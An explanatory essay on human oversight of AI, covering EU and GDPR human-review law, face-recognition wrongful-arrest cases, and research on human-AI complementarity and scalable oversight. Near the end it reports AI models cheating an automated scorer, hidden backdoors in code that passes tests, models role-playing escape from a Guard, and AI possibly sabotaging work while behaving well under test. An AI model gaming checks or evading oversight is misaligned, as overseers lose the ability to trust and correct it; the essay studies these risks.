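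The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the main users of these systems, so national legislatures could remove much of the rule's effect. The rule also does not apply yet. The EU had planned to begin enforcing such duties in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

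Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Developers had to design for oversight, but users only had to follow the instructions and had no duty to train the overseer or prevent fatigue. The final Act partly fixes this in Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is still open to the criticism that nobody has said how to verify that the overseer protects people's rights.

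Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the outcome. A shop could fall under this rule if it automatically barred customers because software had matched them to a list of shoplifters.

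The word "solely" seems to give organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which state that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Washington State's face recognition law similarly requires "meaningful human review" by trained people who can alter the decision. Neither standard requires the reviewer's disagreements to be correct. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes the related complaint that European law gives no guidance on judging the quality of a human review carried out afterwards.

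Article 22 also rarely applies to the police, because the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. A separate EU directive forbids purely automated police decisions with adverse effects, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. British public bodies must by law consider how their policies affect equality between groups, and the force had never satisfied itself that its software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it.

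The Court of Appeal held that this human failsafe was not enough. The equality duty concerns how a public body makes its policy, so a check on individual matches can't replace an inquiry into the software. The judges added that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, which is why English judges warn juries about identification evidence. They also held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse the force.

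This ruling is the legal answer closest to Green's argument, because it stopped a police force from using its officers as a reason not to test its algorithm. But the court did not find that the software was biased, and it set no error rate that the software or the officers had to meet. White and colleagues quote the British code of practice on surveillance cameras, under which a human should intervene before any decision that harms an individual. They support that rule but think it is insufficient, because reviewers without tested ability and training can introduce errors.

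Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also declined, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from being sued personally. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

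People were involved at every step of this arrest. A detective handled the match and obtained a warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained it had he fully explained how he reached his conclusion. A judge who issues a warrant is another human check, but that check could hardly work here if the judge did not know that the case rested on a face match. The ruling thus calls for honesty between the people in the chain as well as evidence from outside it.

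On the facts alleged, the lawsuit against the detective doesn't fit Elish's crumple zone well. Kilmer had time to investigate, and, according to the complaint, his department's policy treated a match only as a lead. The department would be a better defendant if it had pressed detectives to make arrests quickly or given them no training in what a match means.

Courts will still have to decide what counts as corroboration. If a detective's own comparison of the two photographs is enough, police could satisfy the rule without the independent evidence that Detroit's settlement requires. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

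## What does face matching show about overseeing other AI that outperforms people?

In the face matching experiments, people helped by a good algorithm did better than people alone but worse than the algorithm alone. Experiments on many other tasks have had the same result, so the cause is probably not specific to faces. The face results are a poorer guide to tasks where people can check an answer without working it out themselves, because nobody can check a face match that way.

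### The same pattern in 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. The tasks ranged from identifying birds to spotting fake hotel reviews, so the team converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

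| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Most face reviewers are in the situation shown in the last row. In one group of experiments in the review, an AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, which closed 78% of the gap between them and the AI but still left them less accurate than it was. On bird photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

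Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The face experiments fit this explanation, since participants were much less accurate than the algorithm and poor at judging when to defer to it.

Medicine doesn't seem to be an exception. Some of the experiments tested doctors and others tested students or online workers, but the type of participant made no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that professional training alone lets people improve on a better AI. Kurvers and colleagues found that pooling doctors' diagnoses helped mainly when the doctors were similarly accurate. So a doctor's accuracy relative to the AI's probably matters more than a medical degree.

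The averages combine experiments with very different results. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the averages mostly describe that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be negative.

### Answers that a supervisor cannot judge

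Developers train language models partly by asking people to rate the models' answers and reinforcing the answers they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted, so training would reinforce code that merely looks right.

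Researchers call trying to solve this problem scalable oversight or amplified oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, connect it directly to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, arguing that if people struggle to add anything to an AI that outperforms them, it makes sense to find the cases where people are still better and ask them only about those.

### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

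Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this on fact-checking. They built an AI that searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of volunteers was right on 80.6%.

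The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the volunteers were right on 71.3%. Using the volunteers' answers for those sentences reduced the number of errors by 30 and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tried nine ways of showing volunteers the AI's work. Volunteers who saw both its reasoning and its verdicts did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. Volunteers who saw only its search results and the quotations it selected did better where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. With this kind of help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

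A quotation gives a rater new evidence, as a time card does for a detective with a face match, while a verdict only adds another opinion. This parallel is an inference, but it may explain why seeing a similarity score helped reviewers so little, since a face algorithm has no quotations to show.

The gains may be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on the same sentences, though a range of other cut-offs also worked. Human raters also supplied the correct answers, which would favour the volunteers if both groups made the same mistakes. The quotations, which had been the best form of help, no longer improved the volunteers' accuracy after they had gained practice, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

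Jain also led two later projects, which found much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on science, long documents, facts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. The last column shows the accuracy of an imaginary referee who picks the right answer whenever either the people or the AI gave it.

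| Study | People | AI | Combined | Perfect referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, people unaided | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not given |
| Xu and colleagues, people unaided | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 62.5% | 65.3% | on average 0.3 points below the better of the two | 78.0% |

The 0.4-point gain in the test by Xu and colleagues amounts to about four of 952 questions. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was no help in deciding which questions to give to people.

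The last row is more discouraging because people and AI were almost equally accurate there, which made them good candidates under the proximal accuracy rule of combining only judges of similar accuracy. People would have corrected the AI on 12.7% of the items and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, but none of the tested methods for choosing between their answers could reliably distinguish the two groups of items. The potential gain was also unusually large, since the researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which AI did badly. An agency with an excellent face algorithm has far fewer errors to correct, and it has no better method for identifying them.

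### Oversight when the gap widens

A supervisor slightly weaker than an AI may still catch most of its errors, but a much weaker one may catch hardly any. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast oversight deteriorates as that gap grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

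Each model got an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in the particular game. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini would win one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers.

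The next table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and oversight succeeds only if every check does. They used the number of checks that gave the highest chance of success.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
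|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than its large lead over the others suggests. Better judges won more debates, but better debaters did not fool judges more often, which is more encouraging. In Backdoor Code, however, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

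How well oversight works therefore depends on the task as well as the gap in general ability. The face results suggest the same, because the largest accuracy gap at which averaging a person's judgments with the network's still helped was twice as large in one test as in the other. In both fields, it seems that someone has to measure how well each supervisor does on the specific task.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to human supervisors. All the players were language models, the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and a model that role-plays an escape might be unable to carry one out. A Houdini also tries to fool the Guard. In face matching, an impostor with a morphed passport photograph tries to fool the reviewer, but the algorithm does not.

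### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a supervisor that trains a system instead of checking its answers one by one. Since nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, they let a weak model stand in for the human. The weak model labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and the team trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

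share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. In a made-up example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student reaches 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The share is 0.5, because the student gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling. The "gap closed" in the face experiments is the same calculation with the roles reversed, because the weaker judge learned the stronger one's answers.

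The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supplied the labels. An adjustment that encouraged it to disagree confidently with the labels raised this to nearly 80%. Models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

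The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this could be worse with human supervisors, because a future model may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors. Developers of face algorithms largely avoid this problem because they label photographs by whose face it is, usually from a name or record, rather than asking people which faces look alike. An algorithm can therefore become better than people at matching faces without copying their errors.

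More recent work has recovered a larger share of the gap, but so far only on small models. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. Nine copies of the company's Claude model then recovered 97% in five days. The copies' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-size model.

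### Errors that are left because nobody sees them

A face reviewer's work gets harder as the algorithm improves, because the remaining false matches are the ones that look most alike. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect something similar when AI systems carry out AI safety research. They argue for this but don't measure it, and the comparison with faces is an inference.

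The cause they describe is different, and probably stronger. A strict threshold removes false matches with lower similarity scores, and these often look dissimilar to people too. Training on human approval directly removes the errors people notice. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and its raters recognise 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model is far better, but its raters catch none of the remaining errors, so their records look the same as they would if the model were perfect.

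Bowkis and colleagues also worry about mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers might not think to look for. Their example is an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested that it is in a test. Such a mistake should be easy to catch in face matching, because the reviewer would see two obviously different people side by side. It is harder to catch in a research report, where it could be in many more places.

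Their other main concern is evidence that looks independent but isn't. A hundred studies by copies of the same AI may all contain the same mistake, and someone who counts them as separate findings will be far too confident. Three of the police departments that pursued Kimberlee Williams made this error on a small scale when they all relied on one resemblance.

### Comparing the reviewer with the system alone

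Researchers on AI oversight also conclude from their own data that reviewers should be judged by whether the final decisions are better than the system's own. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many studies only compare people who have AI help with people who don't, which is a much easier test to pass.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* shows that the easier test can be misleading. In one arrangement, a Gemini model split each task into parts and suggested answers that people could edit. Groups of three people voted on each item, and their accuracy rose from 62.5% without this help to 64.5% with it. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall gain came from people agreeing with Gemini more often when it was right. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people recognised the danger 84.9% of the time with the help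 and 89.7% without it. The study did not assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Testing whether human review improves on the system alone requires knowing the correct answers, which is unusually easy with faces. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a fingerprint can often settle which. Nobody can look up whether a new AI system will behave safely in situations it has never encountered. Researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, but planted errors may differ from real ones, which is also a fair criticism of the face experiments.

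The right answer to some questions depends partly on what people want. Jain and colleagues point out that AI may predict human preferences well but still has to consult people in completely new situations. Face matching is different because whether two photographs match does not depend on anyone's preferences.

They also argue that an AI might one day deliberately sabotage its work. Tests of average accuracy could miss this if the AI behaved well whenever it was tested. A human check might then be worth keeping even if it added small errors when the AI was working normally. Reviewers in the face experiments largely ignored an algorithm that was obviously bad, but they would find it harder to resist a system that hid its failures.

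### Where checking is easier than doing

A reviewer checks a face match by matching the faces again, so a person who is worse at matching is also worse at reviewing. Burns and colleagues observe that scalable oversight methods usually rely on problems that people can divide into parts, or on answers that are easier to check than to produce. Face matching offers little of either. An examiner can compare ears and scars one at a time, but still has to judge from all the features together whether the faces belong to the same person.

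Dividing a task does help with some other work. Xu and colleagues had an AI split hard questions into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure of. People's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, though each figure comes from 30 questions or fewer. Their accuracy did not rise on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers think the smaller questions covered what the conversation said but not whether the speaker was lying.

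Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of an answer that is easier to check than to find. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program could not have found these proofs, but it can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A weaker checker can therefore reliably oversee a stronger system here, which human reviewers of face matches have not managed to do.

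Most of the release does not have this protection yet. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. OpenAI says results without a Lean version could contain problems.

A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lean also can't show that a result is new or important.

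Mechanical checks on other work miss more. The programs in the Backdoor Code game had to pass all their original tests, but they still contained a hidden function. In Anthropic's experiment, a computer scored the Claude models' ideas automatically, and some of the models cheated. One skipped the weak teacher and instructed the strong model to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Both would have counted as successes on score alone, but Anthropic detected the cheating and disqualified the entries.
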